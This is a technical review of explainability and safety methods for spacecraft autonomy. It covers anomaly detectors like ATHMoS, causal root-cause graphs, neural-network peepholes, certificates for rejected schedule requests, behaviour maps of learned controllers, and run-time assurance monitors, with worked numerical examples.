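The developers chose statistical features so that they could tell an engineer why a window looked odd, for instance because it was unusually noisy. Schlag, O'Meara and Wickler, in *Numerical Analysis of Automated Anomaly Detection Algorithms for Satellite Telemetry*, point out that features learned by a neural network don't correspond to known quantities, so the engineer would get only a time and a score. They also added ten learned features to the usual statistics and tested the combination on reaction-wheel temperature data with a known fault. The scores were lower in a normal month, as they should be, but they barely reached the alarm threshold during the fault.

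The year of training data is unlabelled, so it may contain faults. A clustering algorithm groups similar windows, and the software discards behaviour that appears in less than 1% of them. The rest becomes the model of normal behaviour.

To score a new window, ATHMoS treats its statistics as the coordinates of a point and looks at the nearest points in the model. It uses their distances to estimate the intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the nearby points spread out. O’Meara, Schlag and colleagues, in *ATHMoS*, the 2016 paper that introduced the system, give an estimate for a point *q* whose *k* nearest neighbours lie at distances *x*₁ to *x*ₖ, from nearest to furthest:

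ID(*q*) = −*k* / [ln(*x*₁/*x*ₖ) + … + ln(*x*ₖ₋₁/*x*ₖ)]

With three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3, the estimate is 2.0, but with three at 9, 9.5 and 10, it is 19.2. The estimate rises because a point far from its neighbours is about equally distant from all of them.

ATHMoS subtracts the neighbours' average intrinsic dimension from the point's own. If the difference is Δ, the anomaly score is

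max{0, erf[Δ / (λ√2 · *s*)]}

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the same difference among the neighbours, and λ is a setting; raising it makes the detector less sensitive. The error function, erf, turns any positive number into a value between 0 and 1. If the neighbours average 2, *s* is 1 and λ is 6, the distant point scores 99.6% and the ordinary one 0%.

ATHMoS counts a score above 90% as a detection, but gives it high priority only if all three windows that share the same half hour exceed that threshold. It also compares the window with a second model trained on the past month. If the behaviour is highly unusual for the year but normal for the month, ATHMoS reports a trend, which is less urgent.

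O'Meara and colleagues tried an early version of ATHMoS on past data from TET-1, a small German satellite. On 22 February 2015 the temperature of a reaction wheel jumped but stayed within its fixed limits, so the conventional check sent no warning. ATHMoS flagged the jump, as well as a similar spike 31 days earlier, when operators had noticed other problems on board but had not immediately realised that this temperature was affected.

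### Where ATHMoS falls short

A score of 99.6% means that the window is very unusual compared with its neighbours, not that 996 out of 1,000 such windows contain a fault. A planned manoeuvre can be just as unusual as a failure.

Each statistic is readable, but the score combines them through distances and has no separate term for each one. An engineer who can check every calculation may still need a plot to see which statistic was abnormal. In 2023, Schlag and colleagues still listed such plots as future work. EUMETSAT already had a simple version for its MetOp satellites, with scatter plots of two statistics at a time.

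False alarms have been the main practical problem. With 80,000 parameters, even one false alarm per parameter per year would mean more than 200 a day. Helmsauer, Del Moro and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Novelty Detection in Space Operations*, report trouble with smooth periodic signals such as position, and with flags and counters. The readable design helped the team trace many of the false alarms to a smoothing method that distorted the signal at both ends of the period under analysis, and replacing it nearly eliminated them. For counters, they stopped smoothing and measured the jumps between readings instead.

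Engineers can mark a false alarm as normal, and ATHMoS includes the correction when it retrains. This works only if similar cases are common enough, so a harmless event that happens twice a year may keep causing alarms.

There is far less evidence about missed faults. In a 2025 poster, Helmsauer and colleagues call ATHMoS a success because it detected all relevant anomalies, but there was only one, according to a footnote.

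ATHMoS also works on archived data once a day, so it can't respond to a fault as it happens. The centre has planned a real-time test on board the small satellite CAPTn-1 in 2026–2027. A more basic limitation is that ATHMoS examines each parameter alone, so it can miss a fault in which a wheel's current and speed are each normal but inconsistent with each other. O'Meara and colleagues proposed combining the statistics of several parameters in 2016, and the centre was still planning to do so in 2025.

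### From linked channels to a likely origin

To use several channels in an explanation, engineers need to know which channels affect which others. Correlation alone can mislead them. Suppose a solar panel's current and an antenna's temperature both rise in sunlight. Their correlations with sunlight are 0.9 and 0.8, and their correlation with each other is 0.72. An engineer who saw only the 0.72 might search the power system for the cause of a hot antenna.

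Partial correlation measures what is left of a link between *A* and *B* after accounting for *C*:

*r*(*AB*|*C*) = [*r*(*AB*) − *r*(*AC*) *r*(*BC*)] / √{[1 − *r*(*AC*)²][1 − *r*(*BC*)²]}

In this example the numerator is 0.72 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0, so the apparent link disappears. But if the satellite doesn't record sunlight, the software can't account for *C* and will keep the false link.

Schefels and colleagues applied the PCMCI+ algorithm, which runs many tests of this kind on pairs of channels at different time delays. It produces a causal graph, in which an arrow from one channel to another represents a direct influence. The order of the readings helps determine the direction of the arrows, because a later reading can't cause an earlier one. When two channels change within the same time step, the algorithm may not be able to identify which influenced the other.

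Engineers can then follow the arrows backwards from an alarm, as Rings, Ben Salem and colleagues (2025) propose in *Root Cause Analysis in Causal Anomaly Detection*. Suppose the graph runs from motor current to wheel temperature to heater power, and all three are abnormal. The search ends at motor current, because no abnormal channel leads into it. The real cause might be a worn bearing, but if no sensor measures the bearing, the arrows only lead back to the first channel the wear affects.

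Rings and colleagues tried this on satellite telemetry. *Towards Explainable Anomaly Detection for Satellite Telemetry* (Schefels, Balan and colleagues, 2025), a related study, compared causal graphs with the detectors' own root-cause analysis and identified 16 potential anomalies. The German Aerospace Center has published only summaries of both studies, without figures on how often the method found the true origin.

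The earlier study by Schefels and colleagues, which gives more detail, had mixed results. It used telemetry from ground contacts, such as signal strength and whether the receiver had locked on to the signal. Three detectors together flagged 32 of the 1,447 contacts in 2018, and an engineer judged a quarter of those flagged to be real anomalies. Only one flagged contact matched an error report that engineers had written that year, and the engineer had labelled that contact normal. If experts can disagree about whether an anomaly occurred, they will find it harder to agree on its cause.

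For the causal analysis, the researchers pooled 20 normal contacts and drew a graph, then did the same with 20 others. The two graphs were fairly similar. A graph from a single contact with a confirmed anomaly looked quite different, but graphs from three single normal contacts also differed from the pooled graphs and from one another. The researchers concluded that they couldn't use such graphs to tell the anomalous contact from normal ones.

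The graphs are also limited to influences that act within a second, because readings were half a second apart and the algorithm looked back two steps. They would miss the effect of a motor that warms a wheel over several minutes. The method also assumes that the data include every common cause and that the relationships stay the same over time, but a fault may well change those relationships.

A causal graph describes the satellite, not the detector, so even if it correctly shows where a fault began, that may not be what triggered the alarm. One of the three detectors, GANF, learns a graph of dependencies as part of its scoring, but the researchers drew their causal graphs with separate software.

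### How a peephole works

Researchers from the University of Bologna, Thales Alenia Space and ESA have tried reading a middle layer of an ordinary neural network. Their method, published in *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites* (Capelli and colleagues, April 2026), compresses the numbers passing through the layer, sorts them into clusters and labels each cluster with a fault type. It grew out of work on image classifiers in *SVD-based Peephole and Clustering to Enhance Trustworthiness in DNN Classifiers* (Manovi, Capelli and colleagues, 2024). It is still a post-hoc explanation, because it leaves the trained network unchanged.

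A typical layer takes a list of numbers *x* and computes *y* = *Wx* + *b*, where *W* holds the weights and *b* the biases. If *A* is the matrix *W* with *b* added as a last column, and *x̄* is *x* with a 1 added at the end, this becomes *y* = *Ax̄*. Singular value decomposition splits the matrix into three:

*A* = *P*Σ*Q*ᵀ

The columns of *Q* are directions in the layer's input, and the columns of *P* are directions in its output. Σ holds the singular values, which give the strength with which the layer passes on each input direction, from strongest to weakest. Engineers keep only the κ strongest input directions, as a matrix *Q′*, and calculate

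*v* = *Q′*ᵀ*x̄*

This "corevector" *v* contains κ numbers. Suppose a layer has two inputs, *a* and *b*, and outputs 3*a* and 0.1*b*. The singular values are 3 and 0.1, so if κ is 1, the method keeps *a* and drops *b*. The choice depends only on the weights, so if *b* were usually a hundred times larger than *a*, the method would discard the input that contributed more to the output.

The next step is to rescale the corevectors and fit a Gaussian mixture, which describes them as *C* overlapping bell-shaped clusters. Cluster *j* has a centre μⱼ, a covariance matrix *K*ⱼ that gives its width and shape, and a weight φⱼ for its share of the data. How well *v* fits cluster *j* is

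γⱼ(*v*) = φⱼ / √[(2π)^κ det *K*ⱼ] × exp[−½ (*v* − μⱼ)ᵀ *K*ⱼ⁻¹ (*v* − μⱼ)]

Dividing each γⱼ by the sum of all of them gives *d*ⱼ, the probability that *v* belongs to cluster *j*. The list of these probabilities is *d*.

To name the clusters, engineers run examples of known faults through the network. They count *u*ᵢⱼ, the number of examples of fault type *i* that land in cluster *j*, and divide by the total for that cluster. The result, *U*ᵢⱼ, is the share of cluster *j* that consists of fault type *i*. For a new alarm, the peephole is

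*p* = *Ud*

It contains one probability for each named fault type.

Here is an invented case with two clusters and two fault types. Of 100 examples in the first cluster, 80 were offsets (a constant shift in the signal) and 20 were noise. Of 100 in the second, 10 were offsets and 90 were noise. *U* therefore has the rows (0.8, 0.1) for offset and (0.2, 0.9) for noise. Let *v* be a single number, and let the clusters have centres at −1 and 1, equal weights and a variance of 1. If an alarm gives *v* = −0.55, it fits the first cluster three times as well as the second, so *d* = (0.75, 0.25). Then

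- offset: 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.625
- noise: 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.375

The engineer would read this as "probably an offset, but possibly noise".

If a new kind of fault gives *v* = −30, the value is far from both clusters, but so much further from the second that *d* is almost (1, 0). The peephole becomes 0.8 for offset and 0.2 for noise, which looks more certain than before. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the method labels every fault as one of the types on its list.

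A separate check could catch this. In the doctoral thesis *Theory and Applications of Pervasive Signal Processing*, Manovi (2026) suggests calculating a confidence score from how far the network's internal values are from those it produces for normal telemetry, or from how badly they fit every cluster. The satellite would raise an alarm by itself only if both the anomaly score and the confidence were high. If the anomaly score were high but the confidence low, it would record the data and leave any drastic response to people on the ground. A new kind of fault could easily produce a high anomaly score with low confidence.

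### The reaction-wheel test

Capelli and colleagues tested peepholes on telemetry from an ESA Earth-observation mission with four reaction wheels. Each wheel supplied four channels, and each window held 16 readings from each of the 16 channels. The detector was an autoencoder with about two million parameters, trained on 850,000 normal windows. They took the peephole from the last layer of the encoder, using 50 directions and 50 clusters. This layer outputs 256 numbers, as many as there are readings in a window, so the network hardly compresses the telemetry.

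The researchers added five kinds of artificial fault to normal telemetry, first to all 16 channels and then to the channels of one wheel at a time. They measured detection by the AUC, the probability that a faulty window scores higher than a normal one. An AUC of 0.5 means detection is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. With faults on all channels, the AUC was 1 for every type of fault. The table gives the results for faults on a single wheel.

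| Fault type | Change to the signal | Detection (AUC) | Type most often confused with | Did the peephole find the right wheel? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | Random noise added | 1 | Spectral alteration | Easily, on all four |
| Offset | Constant shift | 0.97 | Step | Strong bias towards the first wheel |
| Impulse | One spike | 1 | None reported | Easily, on all four |
| Spectral alteration | Readings mixed together, which changes the signal's frequencies | 1 | Noise | Strong bias towards the first wheel |
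| Step | Shift in half of the window | 1 | Offset | Strong bias towards the first wheel |

Detection was therefore nearly perfect, but the explanations were uneven. Confusing a step with an offset is understandable, since a step covers half the window and an offset covers all of it, and an operator might respond to both in the same way. Naming the wrong wheel is more serious, because an operator might switch off a healthy one.

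### What does the bias towards the first wheel mean?

Capelli and colleagues attribute the bias to the autoencoder and present its discovery as a benefit of peepholes. They have a point, since the AUC values did not reveal the bias and an engineer who learned of it before launch could investigate.

But the test doesn't establish that the autoencoder is at fault. The layer might distinguish all four wheels, and the peephole might lose this information when it keeps only 50 directions or groups the results into clusters. Engineers could check by training a simple classifier on all 256 outputs. If it identified the wheels correctly, the peephole would be at fault. They could also change the order of the wheels in the input and retrain, to see whether the bias stays with the first position or moves with the wheel.

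The bias may also look stronger than it is. Suppose the peephole gives the first wheel 0.28 and the others 0.24 each. Software that reports only the most likely wheel would name the first one every time, although the evidence barely favours it. Displaying all four numbers would at least show the operator that the method can't distinguish between the wheels.

The detector was trained to reconstruct normal telemetry, which it can do without distinguishing between the wheels, so the bias doesn't prove that it is bad at detecting faults. Manovi calls the ability to locate faults "weak but actionable". It seems better than weak for noise and impulses, but an operator would be unwise to act on it for the other three fault types. Peepholes are currently more convincing as a tool for examining a detector on the ground than for choosing which wheel to shut down in orbit.

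### Synthetic faults and one real anomaly

With artificial faults, researchers know the type of each fault and the wheel it affects, so they can count the mistakes. But they used the same five fault types to name the clusters and to test those names, so the test shows only how well peepholes recognise faults they have examples of. A worn bearing might raise the current immediately and the temperature later, a pattern that doesn't match any of the five types.

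The faults were also large, with each disturbance as strong as the normal signal. Capelli and colleagues consider this level challenging, but the slow degradation they hope such detectors will catch would begin much smaller.

The method was also run on one real anomaly that experts had found in the test data. The peepholes pointed to an offset or a step, and the plotted telemetry looked like one. This shows that the method can give a sensible answer on a real event, but statistically, one success in one trial rules out only failure rates above 95%. The result also doesn't show whether the explanation is faithful. The anomaly score depends on how well the second half of the network rebuilds the telemetry, and the peephole doesn't examine that half. It reports which known faults produce similar values in one layer, and those values may not be what raised the score.

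### Could it run on board?

A peephole would be most useful on a satellite that can't send all its telemetry down, because five probabilities take up far less of a radio pass than the 256 readings in a window. Capelli and colleagues describe the extra computing as marginal, but they give no running time, memory use or results from flight hardware.

A rough estimate from the design is that the method would add at most about a quarter to the memory the network needs. Fifty clusters with 50 × 50 covariance matrices require 125,000 stored numbers, about 6% of the size of the network, and the 50 directions need about a fifth as many numbers as the layer itself. The software calculates a peephole only after an alarm, and the threshold allows fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 normal windows, so the calculation would add little computing time on average. A flight computer's schedule would still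 have to leave room for it every time.

Manovi reports that autoencoders for telemetry met their real-time limits on the GR740, a radiation-tolerant processor that many European missions use. The thesis estimates the computation needed for the confidence scores, including one based on peepholes, by counting operations. It also describes a much smaller peephole with six directions and five clusters, whose covariance matrices contain only 180 numbers. A satellite computer could almost certainly handle that, but engineers would still need to measure how well the smaller peephole can tell faults and wheels apart with only six directions.

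## Explaining and limiting autonomous plans and manoeuvres

A fault detector usually advises a person, but a planner or controller acts, so people need to know what it might do next as well as why it did something. How much they can find out depends on its design. If a planner searches for the best schedule under written rules, software can work out exactly why it made its choices. A network trained by trial and error has no such rules, so engineers study it by experiment or limit what it can do.

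### Why was this observation left out?

An imaging satellite often receives more requests than it can carry out. Many planners treat choosing among them as an optimisation problem. Engineers give each request a value and write the satellite's limits, such as its memory size and the time it needs to turn between targets, as constraints. A program called a solver then looks for the schedule with the highest total value that meets every constraint.

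The same solver can explain why a request was rejected. Software adds a constraint that the rejected request must be in the schedule, then runs the solver again. If no schedule satisfies all the constraints, the request was impossible; otherwise, it was possible but would have lowered the total value.

Suppose a satellite has 4 GB of free memory, needs three minutes to turn between targets, and has three requests to consider before it can next send data to the ground.

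| Request | Time of image | Data | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wildfire (compulsory) | 10:00 | 2 GB | 10 |
| Dam | 10:02 | 2 GB | 5 |
| Harbour | 10:08 | 2 GB | 6 |

The solver chooses the wildfire and the harbour, and an operator asks why it left out the dam. Forcing the dam into the schedule makes the problem impossible. The software then removes the other constraints one at a time to see which of them matter:

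1. Without the memory limit, the problem is still impossible, because the satellite can't turn from the wildfire to the dam in two minutes. The software discards the memory limit.
2. Without the turning time, the satellite could photograph both. The turning time is part of the reason, so the software puts it back.
3. If the wildfire were not compulsory, the satellite could photograph the dam instead. The software keeps this constraint too.

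The result is a minimal infeasible subset, a set of constraints that conflict but would stop conflicting if any one of them were removed. The operator learns that the wildfire image is compulsory and that the satellite can't turn from the wildfire to the dam in time. Doubling the memory would not have made room for the dam, though someone who looked only at the finished schedule might have blamed the memory because the two chosen images fill it.

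The operator may also want to know the smallest change that would add the dam to the plan. Suppose the satellite could photograph it at 10:03, from a slightly worse angle. This removes the conflict and is a smaller change than cancelling the wildfire image. But when the solver runs again, it still selects the wildfire and the harbour, because the memory holds only two images and the harbour is worth more than the dam. The explanation is now that including the dam would mean dropping the harbour and losing one point of value. To include the dam, the operator would have to move its image to 10:03 and either raise its value above 6 or free another 2 GB.

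### What the "Why Not?" study measured

Khan (2026) developed this approach for Earth-observing satellites in *Why Not?*. Khan calls each explanation a certificate because software can check it against the constraints. To find the smallest change that makes the request possible, the method gives a weight to each thing an operator could adjust, such as the cloud limit, the memory reserve or the number of ground contacts, and looks for the combination of changes with the lowest total weight. It then solves the whole schedule again to confirm that the change works.

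Khan's main test used the real orbits of three radar satellites, with ten requests over 12 hours and a single ground station in Svalbard. Two satellites never came within reach of the station. The third did, but it had only 1.6 GB of free memory at the start, and each image needed 1.8 GB. The solver scheduled one request and left out the other nine, two because of trade-offs and seven because no schedule could include them.

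The certificates for those seven requests cited 15 constraints in total, and every one passed Khan's checks. Each request became possible after Khan made a change based on its certificate. Eight solver runs with different random settings produced the same explanations. Khan points out that the method mathematically guarantees some of these results, so the perfect scores mainly show that the software works as designed.

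Khan compared the certificates with a post-hoc baseline, meant to represent earlier explanation tools for satellite scheduling that used argument structures, knowledge graphs or language models. The baseline inspected the finished schedule, picked the imaging opportunity with the fewest obstacles, and reported those obstacles. It made two kinds of mistake:

- It gave a non-causal reason for 29% of the impossible requests, or two out of seven. In both cases it cited a missing ground contact as well as full memory, although the memory alone was enough to block the request. An operator who arranged an extra contact because of this explanation would have done so for nothing.
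- It gave an incomplete conjunction for 100% of the requests that had more than one necessary cause, or three out of three. These requests could have gone to either kind of satellite, but one kind had no ground contact and the other had too little memory. The baseline reported only the missing contact.

The 100% figure sounds worse than it is. Removing either obstacle would have made each of the three requests possible, so an operator who followed the baseline's incomplete answer and arranged a contact would have succeeded. The operator would have missed the option of freeing some memory, which might have been cheaper.

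Both percentages come from a single scenario that Khan designed to produce such conflicts, and the certificates were used as the correct answers. Khan also built the baseline and acknowledges that a version that examined every imaging opportunity would give fewer non-causal reasons. No operators took part, so the study doesn't show whether certificates lead to better decisions.

A certificate can also be correct but incomplete. If the dam image had needed 5 GB, it would have been impossible for two separate reasons. The procedure above would have discarded the memory limit at the first step and reported only the turning problem. An operator who fixed that would have found that the image was still impossible, so it's important to solve the full schedule again after each proposed change.

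The seven certificates took 0.44 seconds on a modern desktop processor. In larger simulated problems with 200 requests, one certificate took 11.3 seconds and the full set took 14 minutes, though several computers could share the work. For batches of 25 to 50 requests, which Khan considers typical, the full set took less than 15 seconds, which is easily fast enough for a planning team on the ground.

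Certificates accurately reflect the solver's constraints, but those constraints may not match reality. If a mistaken cloud forecast rules out a request, the certificate will correctly identify the forecast as the reason. The method also requires written constraints. If a neural network produced the schedule, engineers could still use a solver to check whether a rejected request had been possible, but not to find out why the network selected something else.

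### Mapping a learned controller

A controller trained by reinforcement learning, such as LeLaR, learns by trial and error to earn a reward. The reward formula shows what engineers encouraged, but the controller may have learned something different. Engineers can investigate what it learned by feeding it chosen inputs and recording what it does.

Whitney and Melville (2025), in *Toward Trusted Onboard Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, tried this with a controller for a small satellite called LIME. The controller could choose to let the satellite drift, turn the solar panels towards the Sun, or slow down the reaction wheels, which can't absorb any more rotation once they reach top speed. Each training run simulated six months in orbit. The reward depended on how long the satellite survived, and a run ended with a penalty if the battery emptied or the wheels reached their limit.

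Whitney and Melville then mapped the controller's behaviour, with one axis showing how close the wheels were to top speed and the other showing the battery charge. They kept all other inputs, such as position and attitude, at ordinary values. They ran the controller at each point and coloured the point according to the action it chose. An operator who knows nothing about neural networks can judge such a map, for example by checking that the controller chooses to charge when the battery is nearly empty.

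The first map looked random, even at the extremes, where the right action was obvious. The researchers made the simulation harsher by giving the satellite a smaller battery and a lower top wheel speed, then retrained the controller. The second map had a clearer but bad pattern, with the controller drifting at almost every battery charge and wheel speed. Perhaps the simulated satellite still survived too easily, so the reward did little to favour other actions.

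Before anyone relied on the controller, the map showed that it ignored the battery. Whitney and Melville had picked the version with the highest average reward, and that score alone would not have revealed the problem. In orbit, the controller's software ran in isolation and only recorded what it would have done.

After launch, the team also found that the onboard software was putting telemetry into the wrong columns, so the controller received wheel speeds in place of other measurements. Some units also differed from those in the simulator. The maps had not exposed these mistakes because they were in the data reaching the controller. Whitney and Melville suggest comparing the outputs of the ground and onboard versions, but this would catch such errors only if the comparison began with raw telemetry. The team changed the software to identify each measurement by name instead of by position.

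### What a map can miss

A map with two axes covers only a small part of the situations a controller could face. Suppose a controller charges a low battery when the satellite is steady but not when it is spinning. If every test used to make the map has a steady satellite, the map will not show this failure. With 100 values on each axis, adding spin as a third axis would increase the number of tests from 10,000 to a million.

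A map of a controller's decisions can miss narrow faults between the tested points. If engineers test the battery charge at every 2%, they will miss a fault that appears only between 50.5% and 51.5%. The map also shows each decision separately, but a series of reasonable decisions can still go wrong. For example, a controller might switch between charging and slowing the wheels so often that it never finishes either.

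Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, look for better ways to choose tests when a controller almost never fails. One option is to focus on situations where the controller earns low rewards, since these often lead to failures. If that finds nothing, they recommend spreading tests evenly over the possible inputs. Failures tend to cluster, so a new test far from tests the controller has already passed is more likely to reveal a failure than a nearby one.

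Engineers can also train a second network to find a controller's weaknesses. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing* (2026), one network controls a simulated lander while another chooses disturbances, within physical limits, to make the lander perform badly. Random testing often draws each disturbance independently, but real disturbances may persist or occur together. A steady push can carry a lander far off course, while random pushes of the same strength partly cancel out. In early experiments with simplified landing physics, the second network found weaknesses that random disturbances had missed, which is a good reason to add such tests.

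### Formulas and rules that imitate the controller

LIME, an explanation method that shares its name with Whitney and Melville's satellite, approximates a model near one input. Some researchers instead look for a simple model that approximates a controller over its whole range.

*ReShap* (2026) does this for networks trained to play a lunar-landing game. Its stand-ins are logistic regressions, which turn a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability for each action. In one example, the formula for firing the main engine multiplies the lander's vertical speed by −66.1. This speed is negative during a fall, so falling faster makes firing more likely. The formulas for the two side engines multiply the tilt by −66.7 and 58.8, so the direction of the tilt determines which engine it favours. An engineer can see at once that these reactions are sensible.

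The same work includes a prompt for a language model to explain decisions using the formula's probabilities. The resulting text would describe the formula, so it would be faithful to the network only where the formula and the network agree.

*ORCAID* (2026) uses rules instead of formulas and handles controllers whose commands can take any value in a range, as LeLaR's torques can. A rule can test a combination of inputs, such as position and speed, which often describes motion better than a separate limit on each.

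Engineers need to measure how often either kind of stand-in disagrees with the network, and in what situations. A 99% match may be poor evidence if the remaining 1% includes the last few metres of a docking. If the stand-in controls the spacecraft as well as the network does in tests, engineers might prefer to fly it instead.

### Putting a model in a safety cage

Maps and stand-ins leave some uncertainty about what a controller will do, so engineers can use a safety cage to limit the consequences. ECSS advises them to start with the failures identified in their system analysis. For each serious failure, they look for a warning condition that occurs while there is still time to act, and a response that would prevent the damage. The response can block a change, such as opening a valve further, or force one, such as closing the valve.

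The handbook's main example is a lunar lander that uses a learned model to estimate its height and decide when to fire its engines. Firing too early wastes fuel, which the lander may have to spare, but firing too late makes it crash, so the cage has to guard mainly against overestimates of height.

ECSS suggests running a classical algorithm alongside the lander's learned model, which would be more precise but less predictable. Other software compares the two estimates and checks whether the sensor data resemble the model's training data. A gate then selects which estimate to use, and can give the classical one more weight as the lander approaches the surface. The lander may also need a second sensor, because a fault in a shared sensor could make both estimates wrong.

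Suppose the lander is 100 metres up. The learned model estimates 160 metres, and the classical algorithm estimates 110 metres, give or take 15. The classical algorithm's error can't account for the 50-metre difference, so the gate rejects the learned estimate. The classical estimate is still 10 metres too high, so engineers would have to set the engines to fire early enough to allow for that.

They also have to decide how far the learned model's estimate may differ from the classical algorithm's. ECSS says a cage should be neither too tight nor too loose. A gate with a 5-metre limit would reject many of the learned model's good estimates because of the classical algorithm's own errors, while one with a 60-metre limit would have accepted the dangerous estimate.

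The handbook also describes a planned mission in which a learned model will estimate the distance to another spacecraft from camera images. A Kalman filter, a classical method that combines measurements with a prediction of motion, will calculate a range for the expected distance. If the model's estimate is outside that range, the spacecraft can return to its other sensors or move away.

For category B software, ECSS suggests limiting the hardware that the cage and the learned model share, so that one failure is less likely to disable both. When the cage rejects an output, the system can record the inputs and outputs for engineers to study. ECSS also warns that the spacecraft may pass through other unsafe states on its way back to a safe one. For example, a satellite turning back to a safe attitude might sweep its camera across the Sun.

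### Run time assurance and a braking example

Run time assurance applies the same idea to a controller's commands. A monitor checks each command before the spacecraft carries it out and changes any that would break a safety limit.

To do this, the monitor has to act before the spacecraft reaches the limit. Suppose a spacecraft is moving in a straight line towards a boundary it must not cross, and ignore the effects of orbital motion. It can brake at *a* = 0.01 m/s² and is *d* = 50 metres from the boundary. Stopping from a speed *v* takes a distance of *v*²/(2*a*), so the highest safe speed is

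*v*ₘₐₓ = √(2*ad*) = √(2 × 0.01 × 50) = 1 m/s

At 1.2 m/s, the spacecraft would need 72 metres to stop. Even if it started braking 50 metres from the boundary, it would cross at about 0.66 m/s. A monitor that checked only the spacecraft's position would not detect a problem at 50 metres, although a crossing was already unavoidable.

Now suppose the spacecraft is 50 metres from the boundary and moving at 0.9 m/s, which is safe, and a network commands it to accelerate at 0.01 m/s² for 10 seconds. It would end up 40.5 metres from the boundary, moving at 1 m/s. The limit at that distance is 0.9 m/s, so the command is unsafe.

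A switching monitor would replace the command with a backup, such as full braking. A filtering monitor would look for the safe command closest to the network's. In this case, that command is an acceleration of about 0.0005 m/s², which would leave the spacecraft moving at almost exactly the limit. The spacecraft would then have to brake nearly as hard as it could.

Engineers can write the filter in a general form. Let *h* be the safety margin, which in this example is √(2*ad*) − *v*. The filter chooses the command *u* that is closest to the network's command while satisfying

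d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*)

The function α is zero when *h* is zero and grows as *h* grows. The margin can therefore shrink quickly while it is large, more slowly as it gets smaller, and not at all once it reaches zero. If there are several limits, each has its own margin, and the filter looks for a command that satisfies all the limits at once.

### Tests in the STARS programme

The US Air Force Research Laboratory developed monitors like this in a three-year programme called Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space (STARS). *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes the programme's work on a hypothetical mission in which one or more small spacecraft inspect another. Neural networks control the inspectors, and the monitor enforces up to 14 constraints. These keep the spacecraft apart, protect sensors from the Sun, and maintain acceptable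 temperatures and battery charge. One requires that an inspector would not drift into a collision if its thrusters failed. Most of the constraints suit a filter, but a few, such as the limit on total fuel, need a switching monitor.

Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, used the braking formula in one of their constraints. Their simulated inspector can brake at 0.078 m/s², so with a gap of 50 metres the formula would allow it to approach at 2.8 m/s. One stricter constraint limits the speed along each axis to 1 m/s, and another lowers the speed limit as the inspector gets closer, to about 0.32 m/s at 50 metres. The lower speeds leave more time to respond if something fails.

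They tested the networks and the filter on drones inside a cage. A computer calculated how the spacecraft would move, and the drones flew the same path at a smaller scale. In some tests, the network and the filter received the drones' measured positions as feedback, including the disturbances of real flight. The system continued its inspection and stayed within its limits. This is good evidence that it can tolerate imperfect measurements, but weaker evidence about real spacecraft, because the thrusters and the orbital motion were still simulated.

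A monitor also has to run fast enough on a spacecraft's computer. *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance* (Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) reports tests on three commercial processors and one radiation-tolerant one, in which a network and a standard filter together took less than 20 milliseconds. The later overview by Hobbs and colleagues gives a maximum "well below 2 milliseconds" for most versions. Either time is short enough for ten commands a second. Some other filters took longer, especially those that calculate in discrete time steps, which often require a slower kind of solver.

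The programme also found that a network trained with an active monitor could come to depend on it in risky situations instead of learning to behave safely. Subtracting some reward for each intervention reduced the problem. A network doesn't have to depend on its monitor, though. Whitney and Melville cite a simulation by Bajenaru and colleagues in which a learned controller never triggered the safety system, while a rule-based controller triggered it 6.85% of the time. The learned controller also photographed slightly more targets.

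STARS built a prototype screen on which operators can change the limits, rank them by priority or switch them off. A timeline shows when the monitor intervened and which limit it was protecting. This explains the monitor's actions clearly, though the network remains opaque. But Hobbs and colleagues left tests with experienced operators to future work, so it isn't yet clear whether the screen would help people judge when to trust the system, or whether they would switch off limits they should keep.

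### Does containment make explanation unnecessary?

InnoCube's 20-degree monitor, the lunar lander's gate and the STARS filter all work without an explanation of why a network gave a command. If engineers can enforce every limit that matters, explaining the network as well may seem pointless.

The case for this view is strong. A limit such as √(2*ad*) is short enough to check by hand, and it applies even to commands that nobody anticipated. Explanations usually come after a command, may be unfaithful, and don't prevent anything by themselves. A monitor's own actions are also easy to explain accurately: it braked because the speed was 1.2 m/s and the limit was 1 m/s.

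But engineers have to know the limits in advance, and the spacecraft has to measure whether it is within them. If a faulty thruster halves the braking force in the example above, stopping from 1 m/s takes 100 metres instead of 50. If a sensor reads 50 metres when the real distance is 40, the monitor will allow a speed from which the spacecraft can't stop in time. Engineers can add margins for errors they expect, but they can't set a limit for a danger nobody has thought of. An explanation might help them discover one. For example, a map might show that a controller always steers the spacecraft in from the side where glare blinds its camera.

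A safe action can still be wrong for the mission. LIME's controller mostly let the satellite drift, which would not break a speed limit and might never point a sensor at the Sun. A monitor could approve every decision while the satellite did no useful work. Engineers could add limits on poor performance, but they would then have to define good performance in advance, which is often what they hoped the network would learn.

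Safety and mission requirements sometimes conflict. In an orbital test described by Hobbs and colleagues in their 2026 framework for testing spacecraft autonomy, a network had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. About 1,250 seconds into the test, the Sun was so close to the target direction that the network turned the sensor away, which kept it safe but no longer met the pointing requirement. This was the right choice, but a monitor that checked only the angle to the Sun could not have distinguished it from a needless failure to point at the target.

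The same test included a watchdog called BetterNet, a statistical model that predicts a network's performance from its internal values. On the flight data, the predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the sensor missed its requirement. A warning like that could give operators or backup software time to respond, but it would not identify what was about to go wrong.

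An overly strict monitor removes the benefit of using a learned controller. If the monitor in the braking example assumed only a quarter of the real braking power, it would halve the speed limit at every distance, and a spacecraft that followed the limit would take 200 seconds instead of 100 to cover the last 50 metres. Hobbs and colleagues note that some monitors can change only the points a spacecraft steers towards, not its thrust or torque, and that these monitors tend to intervene unnecessarily. Frequent interventions may mean that the limit is too strict or that the network keeps making the same mistake, and engineers have to study the behaviour of both the network and the monitor to tell which.

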